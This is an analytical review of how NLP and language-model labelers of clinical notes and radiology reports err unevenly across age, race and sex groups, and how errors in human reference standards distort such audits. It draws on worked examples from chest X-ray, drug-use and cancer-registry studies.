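Santomartino and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools*, tested the CheXpert rules, GPT-4, RadReportAnnotator (a neural network), and cTAKES (a program for clinical text that combines rules with machine learning). They used 692 reports from MIMIC-CXR, which they chose to balance age, sex, and race and ethnicity, and all 3,665 reports in a dataset from Indiana University. Three radiologists labeled the reports for 14 chest conditions.

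| Labeler | Accuracy, Indiana | Accuracy, MIMIC-CXR | Share of MIMIC-CXR labels scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 91.6% | 76% |
| CheXpert | 92.6% | 90.2% | 100% |
| cTAKES | 84.7% | 88.7% | 100% |
| RadReportAnnotator | 82.9% | 92.2% | 32% |

The last column is calculated from the published counts. The 692 reports have 14 labels each, or 9,688 in total, but GPT-4's accuracy covers only 7,336 of them and RadReportAnnotator's only 3,114. The ranking of the four tools is therefore unreliable.

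These accuracies also overstate how well the tools perform. CheXpert's 90.2% on MIMIC-CXR amounts to 946 wrong labels in 692 reports, or more than one per report. Most of the 14 conditions are absent from most reports, so most of a labeler's accuracy comes from correctly marking conditions absent. If reports averaged one positive label each, a program that marked every condition absent would find no disease but still be right 93% of the time, more often than three of the four tools were on the Indiana reports.

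Error rates differed by age for every tool except RadReportAnnotator on the MIMIC-CXR reports. CheXpert, RadReportAnnotator and cTAKES made the most errors on patients over 80, with a mean error rate of 15.8% and a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Across all ages, the same three tools averaged 9.6% on MIMIC-CXR and 13.3% on the Indiana reports. GPT-4 made the most errors on patients aged 60 to 80, at 8.3%. This figure can't be for MIMIC-CXR alone, because GPT-4's average over all ages there was already 8.4%. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*, a trade press report on the study, gives the over-80 figure for all four tools, although GPT-4's result was different.

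The study's abstract gives results by age but no figures by sex or by race and ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether the labelers did equally well across those groups. The evidence for the age difference may also be weaker than the reported significance (P < .001) suggests, because the team appears, from the totals, to have counted each label as a separate observation, even though one confusingly worded report can cause several errors.

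A higher error rate in older patients does not by itself show differential error. Suppose a labeler finds 80% of the conditions that are present and correctly rules out 97% of those that are absent, at every age. If younger patients have one of the 14 conditions on average, the labeler gets 4.2% of their labels wrong. If older patients have four, it gets 7.9% wrong. The error rate nearly doubles because older patients have more conditions, and the labeler is more likely to miss a condition that is present than to report one that is absent.

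Zhang and colleagues had a radiologist check "No Finding" labels, and the radiologist found 64.1% of them correct. This check has a similar limitation, since the radiologist read only the text of the 1,200 reports, without the image or any other information about the patient. About 200 reports came from each combination of sex and ethnicity. The share of correct labels did not differ significantly between the sexes, the ethnic groups or their combinations, but it did between age groups, and was highest for patients aged 18 to 40 and lowest for those over 80.

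This design measures the label's PPV but not its sensitivity, because the sample contains none of the normal reports that the labeler failed to mark as normal. PPV also depends on how common normal X-rays are in each group. Johnson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 93.6% for this label. If both held at every age, and half of younger patients' reports but only 15% of older patients' reports were normal, the PPV would be 93% for younger patients and 71% for older ones. The audit therefore shows that "No Finding" is less trustworthy for older patients, but not that the rules work less well on their reports.

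The lower PPV is a problem for anyone using the dataset, whatever its cause, because a larger share of the older patients labelled "normal" are actually sick. The image models that Zhang and colleagues trained on these labels also did worst in the oldest group. The results for sex and ethnicity are evidence only against large differences. With about 400 reports in each ethnic group, the audit would usually have missed a true gap of five percentage points between two groups.

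Neither audit reports results for children. Hegde, Ninan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?*, compared commercial and open-source labelers on children's chest X-ray reports because few independent tests use such reports.

### Injecting drug use in Sydney

*Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer answer because it audits a single condition and includes a complete table of errors. It covers 859 patients discharged by the infectious diseases service of a Sydney hospital between 2018 and 2022. Hospitals want to identify people who inject drugs because these patients are at higher risk of serious infections, but there is no billing code for injecting. The best combination of related codes, for hepatitis C and substance use disorder, found only 31.5%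 of the cases.

One researcher read every discharge summary and marked whether it mentioned current or past drug injection. By this reading, 149 patients (17.1%) had injected drugs. The team then gave the same summaries to eight open language models running on local computers. Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model from December 2024, had the best average score across all the items the team wanted to extract. It identified 81.9% of the patients who had injected drugs and wrongly marked only one of the 710 others as having done so.

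The team split the patients at the median age of 52. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Under 52 | 52 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 443 | 416 |
| Injecting drug use, human reading | 121 (27.3%) | 28 (6.7%) |
| Cases the labeler found | 107 | 15 |
| Cases the labeler missed | 14 | 13 |
| False positives | 1 | 0 |
| All positive labels | 108 (24.4%) | 15 (3.6%) |
| Labeler's sensitivity | 88.4% | 53.6% |
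| Labeler's accuracy | 96.6% | 96.9% |

Among patients who had injected drugs, the labeler missed about one in nine of the younger ones and nearly half of the older ones. This is differential error. A difference in prevalence can't produce it, because the comparison includes only patients who had injected drugs. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, which is slightly higher for older patients because so few of them had injected drugs.

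By human reading, injecting was 4.1 times as common in younger patients as in older ones (27.3% against 6.7%). By the automated labels, it was 6.8 times as common (24.4% against 3.6%). When a labeler produces almost no false positives, as here, the calculation is short:

apparent ratio = true ratio × (sensitivity in one group / sensitivity in the other)

A hospital that used these labels to plan services would conclude that patients aged 52 and over made up 12% of the people who inject drugs, when they made up 19%. If the labels were used to test a model that made no errors, its apparent precision would equal the labeler's sensitivity, which was 54% for older patients and 88% for younger ones. An auditor would wrongly conclude that the model raised too many false alarms about older patients.

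The size of the effect is uncertain because it rests on 28 older patients. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in this group runs from 33.3% to 71.4%. With the other figures unchanged, the apparent ratio would be about 11 at the lower end and about 5 at the upper end, which would still exaggerate the true difference.

The labeler found 85.4% of the cases among women and 80.2% among men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It found 88.6% of the cases among Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 79.8% among non-Indigenous patients. This difference could also be due to chance, but it would still raise the apparent ratio between those two groups from 3.1 to 3.6.

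The counts in the study show that the labeler marked 42% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients positive, compared with 12% of non-Indigenous patients. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues report a "demographic parity" of 0.579 for the first group and 0.883 for the second, and describe this as a lower rate of positive labels in the first group, but these figures are the shares labeled negative.

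Demographic parity is also a poor test of a labeler. The team considered a result acceptable if the rate of positive labels in the lower group was at least 80% of the rate in the higher group. A labeler that agreed with the human reader on every patient would have failed this test for Indigenous status, with a ratio of 0.63, because injecting really was more common among the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients in the sample. By age, a perfect labeler would have had a ratio of 0.78, and Llama 3.3 had the same ratio even though it missed almost half of the cases among older patients. The team also compared sensitivity, which did show these missed cases.

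The errors suggest a reason for the age gap. Of the 27 cases the labeler missed, 17 involved past injecting and 10 involved current injecting, often described in subtle or indirect wording. Older patients are probably more likely to have stopped injecting years ago, so their summaries may mention it only in passing. This explanation is a guess, because Goodman‐Meza and colleagues don't break the errors down by age.

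A different labeler might have had a smaller gap. The team chose Llama 3.3 for its average score across many items and examined patient groups only for that model. On injecting drug use alone, two other models had higher F1 scores (0.951 and 0.947, against 0.897 for Llama 3.3), although the differences could be due to chance.

The same labeler overcounted misuse of prescription opioids, marking about 41 patients when the human reader found 14. In most of the false positives, doctors had prescribed the opioid for pain. A group that is prescribed more opioids for pain would therefore get more false labels of misuse. If older patients were such a group, the labels would understate how many of them inject drugs and overstate how many misuse prescription opioids.

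### Opioid misuse and race

In an earlier audit, *Bias and fairness assessment of a natural language processing opioid misuse classifier*, Thompson, Sharma and colleagues (2021) tested a machine learning model that uses hospital notes to estimate the probability that a patient misuses opioids. They used the 1,000 records from its original dataset and 53,974 from an external validation. The classifier missed 32% of the cases among Black patients and 17% among White patients.

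The classifier's sensitivity was 68% for Black patients and 83% for White patients. If opioid misuse were equally common in both groups and the classifier produced no false positives, the labels would make misuse look 18% less common among Black patients than among White patients.

The missed Black patients also had higher risk scores for readmission and death than the missed White patients, and a higher risk score for death than the Black patients whom the classifier identified correctly. This result contradicts the assumption that missed labels do limited harm because labelers mostly miss mild cases. One possible explanation is that the notes of very sick patients deal mainly with their acute illness and mention drug use only briefly.

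The classifier relied on similar words for all groups, with "heroin" and "substance abuse" among the most important. The gap therefore more likely came from differences in how often or how clearly the notes contained those words than from the classifier applying different criteria to Black patients. Thompson and colleagues removed the gap by recalibrating the classifier's probabilities, with little change in the other error rates. This is possible only for labelers that output a probability, which excludes keyword rules that output a plain yes or no.

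*Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* (2022) describes SMART-AI, a neural network that uses notes from a patient's first 24 hours in a Chicago hospital to identify misuse of alcohol, opioids and other drugs. Its developers tested it on 16,917 hospital stays from 2020, comparing its labels with the results of a screening questionnaire that patients had answered, rather than with a human reading of the notes. The tool missed a similar share of cases among Black and White patients, but 29% of its positive labels were wrong for Black patients, compared with 22% for White patients. Among patients aged 45 or older, 30% of positive labels were wrong, compared with 19% among younger adults.

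These shares equal one minus the PPV, so they depend on prevalence as well as on the labeler. Prevalence may explain the age gap, since patients with misuse were typically younger than those without. It doesn't explain the racial gap, because misuse of any kind was more common among the Black patients in the test (7.2%) than among the White patients (5.7%), which should have made positive labels more reliable for Black patients. If the tool found the same share of cases in both groups, it must have wrongly flagged a larger share of Black patients without misuse than of White patients without misuse.

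The developers nevertheless describe the false positive rates, which were at most 3% in every group, as similar. When about 94% of patients don't have the condition, a false positive rate one percentage point higher adds about one wrong label for every six true cases. The developers think the tool may overestimate the risk for Black patients. They also note that the training data included many middle-aged Black people who used heroin, because of the local history of the opioid epidemic.

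Some of these differences could come from errors in the reference rather than in the labeler. *External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* compared a classifier with patients' answers to screening questions, and many of the apparent false positives were probable cases of misuse that the patients had not reported.

Notes about drug use may be especially prone to racial differences. A radiologist's report describes an image in fairly standard terms, whereas a note about drug use depends on what the doctor asked, what the patient was willing to say and which words the doctor chose. Zhu, Mitragotri and Tamang (2026), in *A fairness framework for natural language processing in substance use disorders*, point out that doctors more often describe Black patients as "noncompliant" or "agitated", and that a model can learn to associate these words with overdose risk. They add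 that keyword searches may miss street names for drugs, such as "tranq" for the animal sedative xylazine. A labeler would then miss more cases in groups that use names not on its list.

### Gaps in very small groups

Some reported gaps disappear when researchers collect more data. In *Toward structuring real-world data*, Preston, Wei and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to extract the site, type and stage of a tumor from the records of cancer patients in the western United States. Their reference was the set of entries staff had made in the hospitals' cancer registry. In a test on 7,745 patients from Oregon, the system identified the correct tumor site for 69.6% of White patients and 48.3% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients.

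The second figure came from 29 people. The system was right for 14 of them, and it would have been right for about 20 if it had been as accurate as it was for White patients. A shortfall of six or more would occur by chance about once in 75 comparisons, but the team compared eight tumor attributes across every gender and ethnic group, so one such result is not surprising.

Before dismissing the gap, Preston and colleagues checked whether the system gave weight to words that reveal ethnicity, such as surnames and places. These made up less than 2% of the words it weighted most heavily. The researchers then tested the system on patients from other locations, which gave them more than ten times as much data for every group, and the difference between Pacific Islander patients and the other groups fell below 3%.

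Two audits from 2026 have the same difficulty but no larger second test. In *Graph augmented transformers improve chemotherapy toxicity symptom extraction from clinical notes*, Saquand, Naderalvojoud and colleagues (2026) built a labeler to detect four groups of side effects in the notes of cancer patients. Four people labeled the notes of 106 patients to test it. The average F1 score was 0.82 for Hispanic patients and 0.64 for non-Hispanic patients (p = 0.02). It was 0.73 for women and 0.61 for men (p = 0.07), and ranged from 0.63 for White patients to 1.00 for Black patients (p = 0.14).

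The perfect score is weak evidence because the test set probably included only about four Black patients, who made up 3.8% of the whole cohort. The ethnic difference is also weak evidence, because the team tested nine patient characteristics without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if the labeler worked equally well for everyone, nine independent tests would have a 37% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

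In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues (2026) adapted Llama models to recognize 13 symptoms in the notes of patients with an implanted nerve stimulator and of surgical patients without one. The largest model's precision was 0.95 for both men and women, so a symptom it marked was about equally likely to be correct for either sex. Precision does not measure whether the model missed symptoms more often in one sex than the other.

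The test set included 467 notes from only 29 patients, and its surgical part had one Asian and two Black patients, so Thakkar and colleagues call their comparisons exploratory. The published confidence intervals, 0.92 to 0.97 for men and 0.91 to 0.97 for women, are probably too narrow, because the team calculated them as if each note came from a different person. If a patient's doctor describes symptoms in an unusual way, the same error can appear in a dozen notes.

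### Why age differences recur

The audits found differences by age more consistently than by race or sex.

| Audit | Labeler | Difference found | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santomartino and colleagues | CheXpert, cTAKES, RadReportAnnotator, GPT-4 | Age: most errors over 80, or at 60 to 80 for GPT-4 | Age, for RadReportAnnotator on MIMIC-CXR |
| Zhang and colleagues | CheXpert | Age: lowest PPV over 80 | Sex, ethnicity |
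| Goodman‐Meza and colleagues | Llama 3.3 | Age: sensitivity 54% from 52 up, 88% below | Sex, Indigenous status |
| Thompson and colleagues | Opioid misuse classifier | Race: 32% of cases missed in Black patients, 17% in White patients | — |
| *Development and multimodal validation of a substance misuse algorithm* | SMART-AI | Age and race: more wrong positive marks in older and in Black patients | Race, for missed cases |
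| Preston and colleagues | Neural network trained on registry data | None that held up with more data | Gender, ethnicity |
| Saquand and colleagues | Neural network with a graph of symptom terms | Ethnicity, on weak evidence | Sex, race |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Adapted Llama 3.3 | — | Gender; too few patients to judge race |

Labelers did worse on older patients in all four audits that report an age difference, even though the audits covered different tasks, hospitals and types of software. However, a classifier for unhealthy alcohol use on general medical and surgical wards underestimated the risk of patients aged 18 to 44 compared with older patients. Racial differences were large in one classifier for opioid misuse, were of a different kind in SMART-AI, and did not appear in the "No Finding" labels. No audit found a clear difference by sex.

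The simplest explanation for the age pattern is that older patients' reports are harder to label. Older patients have more diseases, so their reports are longer and more complicated, and they include more old findings that a labeler can mistake for new ones. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility and add that such reports may be harder for the human reader too. If so, human error could account for some of the gap the audit found.

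Differential error can arise because one group's notes are harder to label. If a labeler misses more cases in older patients for this reason, the results are distorted in the same way as if the errors had another cause. The cause does matter for fixing the problem. A better labeler can help if certain wording causes the errors, but no labeler will reliably find a condition that the notes barely mention.

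The available evidence suggests that the difficulty of the reports only partly explains the differences between patient groups. If the same reports were hard for all software, every labeler should do worst on the same patients. Three of the tools that Santomartino and colleagues tested did worst on patients over 80, but GPT-4 did worst on those aged 60 to 80. This suggests that particular tools have their own weaknesses, although the difference could also arise because the study did not score GPT-4 on all of the labels. In Sydney, the number of diseases can't explain the gap in the same mechanical way as for the X-ray reports, because the audit looked at one condition and counted only patients who had it.

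A labeler can also score higher on patients with more conditions. In the chemotherapy notes, the average F1 was 0.54 for patients with one group of side effects, 0.74 for those with two and 0.79 for those with more than two. F1 would largely produce this pattern even if the labeler made the same errors for everyone. Suppose the labeler checks for four symptoms, finds all those a patient has and adds one false one. If the patient has one real symptom, half of the positive labels are wrong and the F1 is 0.67. If the patient has three, a quarter are wrong and the F1 is 0.86. The plain error rate is the same for both patients, since one of the four labels is wrong.

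Using F1 in an audit tends to make a labeler look better on groups with more disease. Using the error rate over a long list of conditions tends to make it look worse on those groups if it misses conditions more often than it invents them. The same errors may therefore lead one study to report that a labeler does worse on older patients and another to report that it does better. Sensitivity and specificity, calculated separately for each condition and group, avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many patients are sick. They can still differ because one group has more subtle cases, so the clearest test of whether one group's reports are harder to label would compare older and younger patients whose reports contain the same findings.

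### How far the results apply to current labelers

These audits mostly cover older software. The CheXpert rules date from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023. The newest general-purpose model among them, Llama 3.3, is two years old and far behind current models. Researchers already use newer models, such as GPT-5.4, to clean the labels of public datasets, but evidence on how these models' errors vary between patient groups lags behind their use. In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues wrote that tests of such tools in the groups most affected by overdoses remain uncommon. They also noted that hospital records often lack the reliable information on race and ethnicity that such tests require.

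Newer models probably make fewer errors, and adapting a model to the task can also help. When Thakkar and colleagues trained the final layer of Llama 3.3 on labeled notes, its F1 rose from 0.75 to 0.92, with the largest gains for rare symptoms that the original model had tended to mark as absent. When a model misses fewer cases overall, its miss rates can differ less between groups. If a new labeler found 98% of the younger Sydney patients who had injected drugs and 90% of the older ones, injecting would appear 4.4 times as common in the younger group, close to the true ratio of 4.1.

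A higher average score does not guarantee that a labeler works equally well for every patient group, because it can improve mainly on the patients for whom it already worked well. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy on the Indiana reports, but its error rate still varied with age. The remaining differences also become harder to detect as labelers improve. Among the 28 older patients in Sydney, finding 98% of the cases instead of 90% means finding about two more people.

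## Errors in the human reference and in the medical record

Most of the audits above count a labeler as wrong when it disagrees with a person who read the same text. That is a fair test only if the person was right. People skip sentences, use different definitions and leave fields blank, and the text they read may be wrong about the patient. If any of these errors is more common in one patient group, an auditor can attribute a gap to the labeler that it didn't cause, or miss a gap that exists.

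### When the software was right and the reference wrong

*External validation of an opioid misuse machine learning classifier* (2021) tested a classifier on the notes from 56,227 hospital stays in Chicago and compared its labels with the results of a drug-use questionnaire that hospital staff gave patients. The labels and questionnaire results differed for 1,091 stays, and in 1,081 of these only the classifier indicated opioid misuse. A reviewer then read the records of the disputed stays and judged misuse at least probable in 533 of them. By that judgment, about half of the classifier's apparent false alarms were errors in the questionnaire reference.

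Some of the 533 patients had not hidden anything. The reviewer rated only 120 cases as definite or highly probable and the other 413 as "probable", a category that included past misuse now in remission. The first screening question asked only about the past year, so a patient who had stopped using heroin ten years earlier could answer truthfully and still count as a case that the questionnaire missed.

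The correction also depends on age. Patients in the "probable" stays averaged 53 years old, compared with 45 in the stays where the reviewer ruled out misuse. The questionnaire therefore probably makes the classifier look worse than it is, especially for older patients. SMART-AI, the Chicago tool with more wrong positive labels among patients aged 45 and over, was scored against the same kind of questionnaire, so errors in the questionnaire may explain part of its age gap.

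The review has its own weaknesses. The reviewer read the same records as the classifier, so a false statement in a note could mislead both. The reviewer saw only the disputed stays, so never saw the cases that both the questionnaire and the classifier had missed.

Trained coders make mistakes too. The US National Violent Death Reporting System covers more than 270,000 suicides. Coders read the investigation files and fill in over 600 items, such as whether the person had a mental health problem, and a second coder checks only 5% of the records. In *Uncovering Intervention Opportunities for Suicide Prevention with Language Model Assistants*, Ranjit, Cho and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B code the written summaries of these investigations. They chose six yes-or-no items on which the model and the coders often disagreed, and asked a suicide prevention expert to code 300 cases without seeing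 either answer. The coders' answer was inconsistent with the summary in 38% of the cases where the model and the coders disagreed, and in 13% of those where they agreed.

The 38% means that the model was wrong in the other 62% of the disagreements, since one of the two must be right on a yes-or-no item. The 13% matters more for audits, because in those cases the model and the coder made the same mistake. On items like these, the model and the coders agreed on roughly two-thirds of a balanced sample. At that rate, the coders' overall error rate would be about 21%, and anyone who reviewed only the disagreements would miss two-fifths of their errors. But these were among the hardest items, and the coders had the full files while the expert had only the summaries, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been correct.

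### Human errors are often omissions

An earlier study of the same death records shows that the coders' errors tend to be omissions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes*, trained classifiers to find suspicious codes. Two people then reread 159 Ohio records in which the code for a family relationship crisis looked doubtful, and found the code wrong in 89. In 87 of those, the coder had missed a crisis described in the text.

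*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 prostate cancer patients at a German hospital for whom staff had left blank the date of a score for how well the patient copes with daily life. The missing information was in the notes of 23 of them. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, had supplied the correct date for 14, but these correct answers had counted as mismatches with the reference. An expert also checked the staff's entries for ten other patients and found that about 7.5% of the entries needed correction.

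Radiologists who label images also miss abnormalities. For *Prevention is better than cure* (2023), an expert rechecked ten X-rays that each of 17 radiologists had labeled as having no abnormalities. The expert found 32 errors in the 170 images. Two radiologists had made none, and two others had made five each.

When a human reader misses cases, a good labeler appears to produce false positives, just as a perfect model appears to raise false alarms when the labeler misses cases. Suppose a reader finds 95% of the cases in younger patients' short reports and 85% of those in older patients' long ones. An auditor would conclude that 5% of the labeler's positive labels are wrong for younger patients and 15% for older ones, even though every positive label is correct. An audit with a single reader, like the one in Sydney, can't rule out this error.

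Differences between readers can also show up as differences between groups if each reader labels different patients. When Wang and colleagues added a state's own records to the training data for physical health crises, the classifier improved on that state in 36 of 43 cases and got worse on the other states in 30 of the 43. This suggests that coders in different states follow different conventions. A comparison of ethnic groups concentrated in different states would mix differences in those conventions with any real difference between the groups.

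Wang and colleagues also checked whether removing the suspicious records changed comparisons between groups, but they had too few cases to tell. In Colorado, for example, the odds of a recorded mental health crisis for Black people relative to White people fell from 0.68 to 0.51 after the removal, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure was 0.07 to 3.7.

### How much readers disagree

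Researchers usually measure agreement between readers with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two readers each mark 10% of images positive at random, they will agree on 82% of the images. Two readers who each mark 10% positive and agree on 90% of the images therefore have a kappa of only 0.44.

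Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, had two radiologists in Cambridge label 650 chest X-rays and, separately, the reports on them. The radiologists agreed much more about the reports than about the images. For the four most common findings, kappa was between 0.80 and 0.94 for reports, while for images it ranged from 0.15 for atelectasis to 0.67 for fluid around the lungs. (This version of kappa counts "uncertain" as a partial disagreement.) An audit that checks only whether the labeler extracted the findings correctly from the report text therefore has a fairly solid reference, provided that its readers are well chosen.

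The choice of readers matters even for text reports. *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports* compared readers' labels for 200 reports with a consensus of experienced radiologists, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. A radiologist with intermediate experience scored 0.77, a medical student 0.71 and an experienced radiographer, who takes X-rays but doesn't normally report on them, 0.57.

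Radiologists don't always agree with themselves. In *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, six radiologists labeled the same 100 chest X-rays twice. Their chance-corrected agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 0.26 to 1, depending on the label.

A majority vote reduces the influence of any one reader, but the result still depends on who votes. In *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, Abdalla and Fine (2023) took the labels that eight radiologists had given the 500 CheXpert test images, repeatedly drew panels of five from the eight, and used each panel's majority vote as the "gold" label. According to *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), a summary of the data, agreement was above 90% for pneumothorax and support devices, but low for pneumonia and consolidation. Any two of these panels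 share at least two radiologists, so panels with no members in common would probably agree less.

Disagreement among readers can by itself create a gap between patient groups. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, scored three radiologists against the majority vote of five others on the same images. The three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five had been unanimous or nearly so, and 63% of the time when the five had split three to two. These rates are close to those predicted by a simple model in the paper, in which a new expert matches the majority about as often as the experts on the panel did.

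Suppose the panel was unanimous on 80% of younger patients' images and split three to two on the rest, while for older patients it was unanimous on half the images and split three to two on the other half. At those rates, the same radiologist would score 89% on the younger patients and 79% on the older ones. Some of that gap is real, because the older patients' images are harder to interpret, but part of it arises because the "correct" answers for older patients are less certain. The score alone doesn't separate the two. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases with high and low agreement.

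### What the report leaves out

The readings described so far mostly test whether people interpret a text or an image consistently. They don't measure how much of what is visible on an image is missing from the report.

Olatunji, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports*, had one group of radiologists read 1,000 chest X-rays and another group read the reports. The two groups disagreed in 433 cases about whether anything was abnormal. The image readers saw an enlarged heart in 121 patients. The report readers marked 37 patients as having one, and only about 13 of those were among the 121. The CheXpert labeler, working from the same reports, marked 240, about twice as many as the image readers saw. A labeler that matched the report readers exactly would have marked 37, less than a third of the number seen on the images.

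Two radiologists reviewed the disagreements and found that most involved things the reporting radiologist had no reason to mention, such as medical devices, findings unchanged since the last X-ray, and conditions unrelated to the reason for the scan. Outright mistakes were rare, but when Jain and colleagues had a radiologist review similar disagreements, one was due to a report that failed to mention fluid around the lungs.

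The largest comparison uses a measurement instead of image readers. In *Discordance Analysis Between Automated Cardiothoracic Ratio Measurements and NLP-Extracted Cardiomegaly Labels*, Li, Dere and colleagues (2025) used software to outline the heart and lungs on 246,904 chest X-rays and divided the width of the heart by the width of the chest. They counted a ratio above 0.55 as an enlarged heart and compared the result with labels from the reports.

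| Share of all images | CheXpert labeler | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| High ratio, labeled as enlarged | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| High ratio, not labeled as enlarged | 13% | 10% |
| Share of high-ratio images with a label | 24% | 43% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. Of the patients whose hearts measured as enlarged, three-quarters had no enlarged-heart label from CheXpert, and more than half had none from the language model.

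These missing labels aren't necessarily labeler errors. If the radiologist didn't mention the heart, a blank correctly reflects the report, but the patient may still have an enlarged heart. Only errors about the patient are certain to matter to someone training an image model. Both labelers read the same reports, and switching from the CheXpert labeler to the language model reduced the unlabeled share from 13% to 10%, so about a quarter of the CheXpert labeler's missing labels were probably due to how it read the text. The remaining 10% could come from reports that didn't mention the heart, mistakes by the language model or mistakes in the measurement.

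The measurement is also automated, and the outlining software can misplace the edge of the heart. A heart also looks wider when the patient hasn't breathed in fully or has fat around the heart. If such errors are more common in heavier or frailer patients, the measurement would be less accurate for them. Li and colleagues give no results by patient group, so their figures show a large gap between reports and measurements but not which groups it affects most.

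Reports also contain diagnoses that someone reading only the image would not make. In the Cambridge data, 59% of the findings that radiologists marked on the images were negative in the reports, and 40% of the findings marked in the reports were negative on the images. Fytas and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the patient's history, which the reporting doctor knew and the image reader did not. For example, a hazy patch on an X-ray can be an infection, fluid or blood, and a fever makes infection more likely.

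Labels drawn from a radiology report can depend on which section is used. When Fytas and colleagues labeled the "findings" and "impression" sections of MIMIC-CXR reports separately, the average kappa between the two sections was only 0.31. The choice between images and reports as the reference also changed the model rankings. The model that ranked first for consolidation when judged against the images ranked thirteenth when judged against the reports.

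The gap can be much smaller for other scans and simpler questions. A team of neuroradiologists who labeled more than 5,000 brain MRI reports concluded in *Labelling imaging datasets on the basis of neuroradiology reports* (2020) that reports alone are very accurate for deciding whether a scan is normal or abnormal. They were more cautious about finer categories, and four of them took over six months to agree on a set of abnormalities and the rules for labeling them.

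### How records can differ between groups

Omissions distort group comparisons when doctors leave out more for some patients than for others. The clearest example in these studies is age. Olatunji and colleagues found that radiologists often left out age-related findings in elderly patients, such as spinal arthritis, a widened aorta and calcium deposits. They might well report the same calcium deposit in a 35-year-old, because it would be unexpected. Even a labeler that extracted every reported finding correctly would then miss a larger share of these cases among older patients.

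If a labeler never marks a condition that isn't in the record, its sensitivity for the patient's true state is the product of two shares:

share of true cases labeled = share the doctor recorded × share of recorded cases the labeler finds

Suppose doctors record 90% of the cases of a disease in one group and 70% in another, where they underdiagnose it. If the labeler finds 95% of the recorded cases in both groups, the labels capture 86% of the true cases in the first group and 67% in the second. An audit that compares the labels with a human reading of the notes would show a sensitivity of 95% in both groups and no differential error.

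Sparse notes have the same effect without any doctor making a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor has a 30% chance of writing down a chronic condition at each visit, the condition will be in the records of 94% of the patients who come eight times but only 51% of those who come twice. Patients who can't easily afford or reach a doctor would look healthier than they are.

The wording of notes can also differ. Xue, Chayko and Singh (2026), in *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, studied 754 notes from a Boston hospital, 366 of them about transgender, nonbinary and other gender-expansive patients. They looked for language that questioned patients' honesty, blamed them for not following treatment or described their behavior negatively, and for references to the wrong gender. They found at least one of these in 62.3% of the notes on gender-expansive patients and 25.5% of the others.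 Without the references to the wrong gender, the figure for gender-expansive patients was still 41.8%. They found these patients by searching for terms such as "nonbinary", so the sample favors notes in which doctors discussed gender and may not represent all gender-expansive patients.

The study measured language and did not check whether the diagnoses were right, but the language could affect the diagnoses. If a doctor writes that a patient "claims" to have chest pain, a labeler could reasonably mark the symptom as uncertain. If the same doubt leads the doctor to order fewer tests, the diagnosis may never reach the notes.

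Records can also put patients in the wrong group. Xue and colleagues did not use the hospital's gender field to match patients because, for gender-expansive people, it often contains the sex assigned at birth. An auditor who compared error rates by that field would count some transgender women as men and have no category for nonbinary patients. This error is in the group variable, so even perfect disease labels would not correct it.

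### If there is no true standard

One could object that these errors leave no reliable reference to audit against. Patients give incomplete answers, coders miss things, and radiologists disagree and leave out of their reports what readers don't need. A senior expert can settle disputes, but Elangovan and colleagues point out that the expert's answer is one more opinion, and another expert might have decided differently. Fytas and colleagues argue that neither images nor reports are the better reference in general, because they are used to answer different questions.

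Several imperfect sources can set limits on the error, even though no single reading can be treated as the truth. When two readers give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Whatever the correct answers are, the readers' error rates must therefore add up to at least the rate at which they disagree. If they disagree on 12% of older patients' records and 4% of younger patients' records, their average error rate is at least 6% for the older patients and 2% for the younger.

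It is only a minimum, because it leaves out the errors that both readers make. Adding more readers of the same kind does not reliably expose these errors. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, and compared individual readings, majority votes and panel discussions to see which produced the most reproducible labels. But six radiologists who all lack the patient's history can still agree on the wrong diagnosis. To find shared errors, an auditor needs a source whose errors have different causes, such as a CT scan to check an X-ray, or an ultrasound to check the heart's measured width.

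Such readings are expensive, and even ordinary ones can be hard to get for each patient group. For *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), researchers selected 332 CheXpert images by age and sex and enrolled four radiologists to read them, but only two contributed more than five readings.

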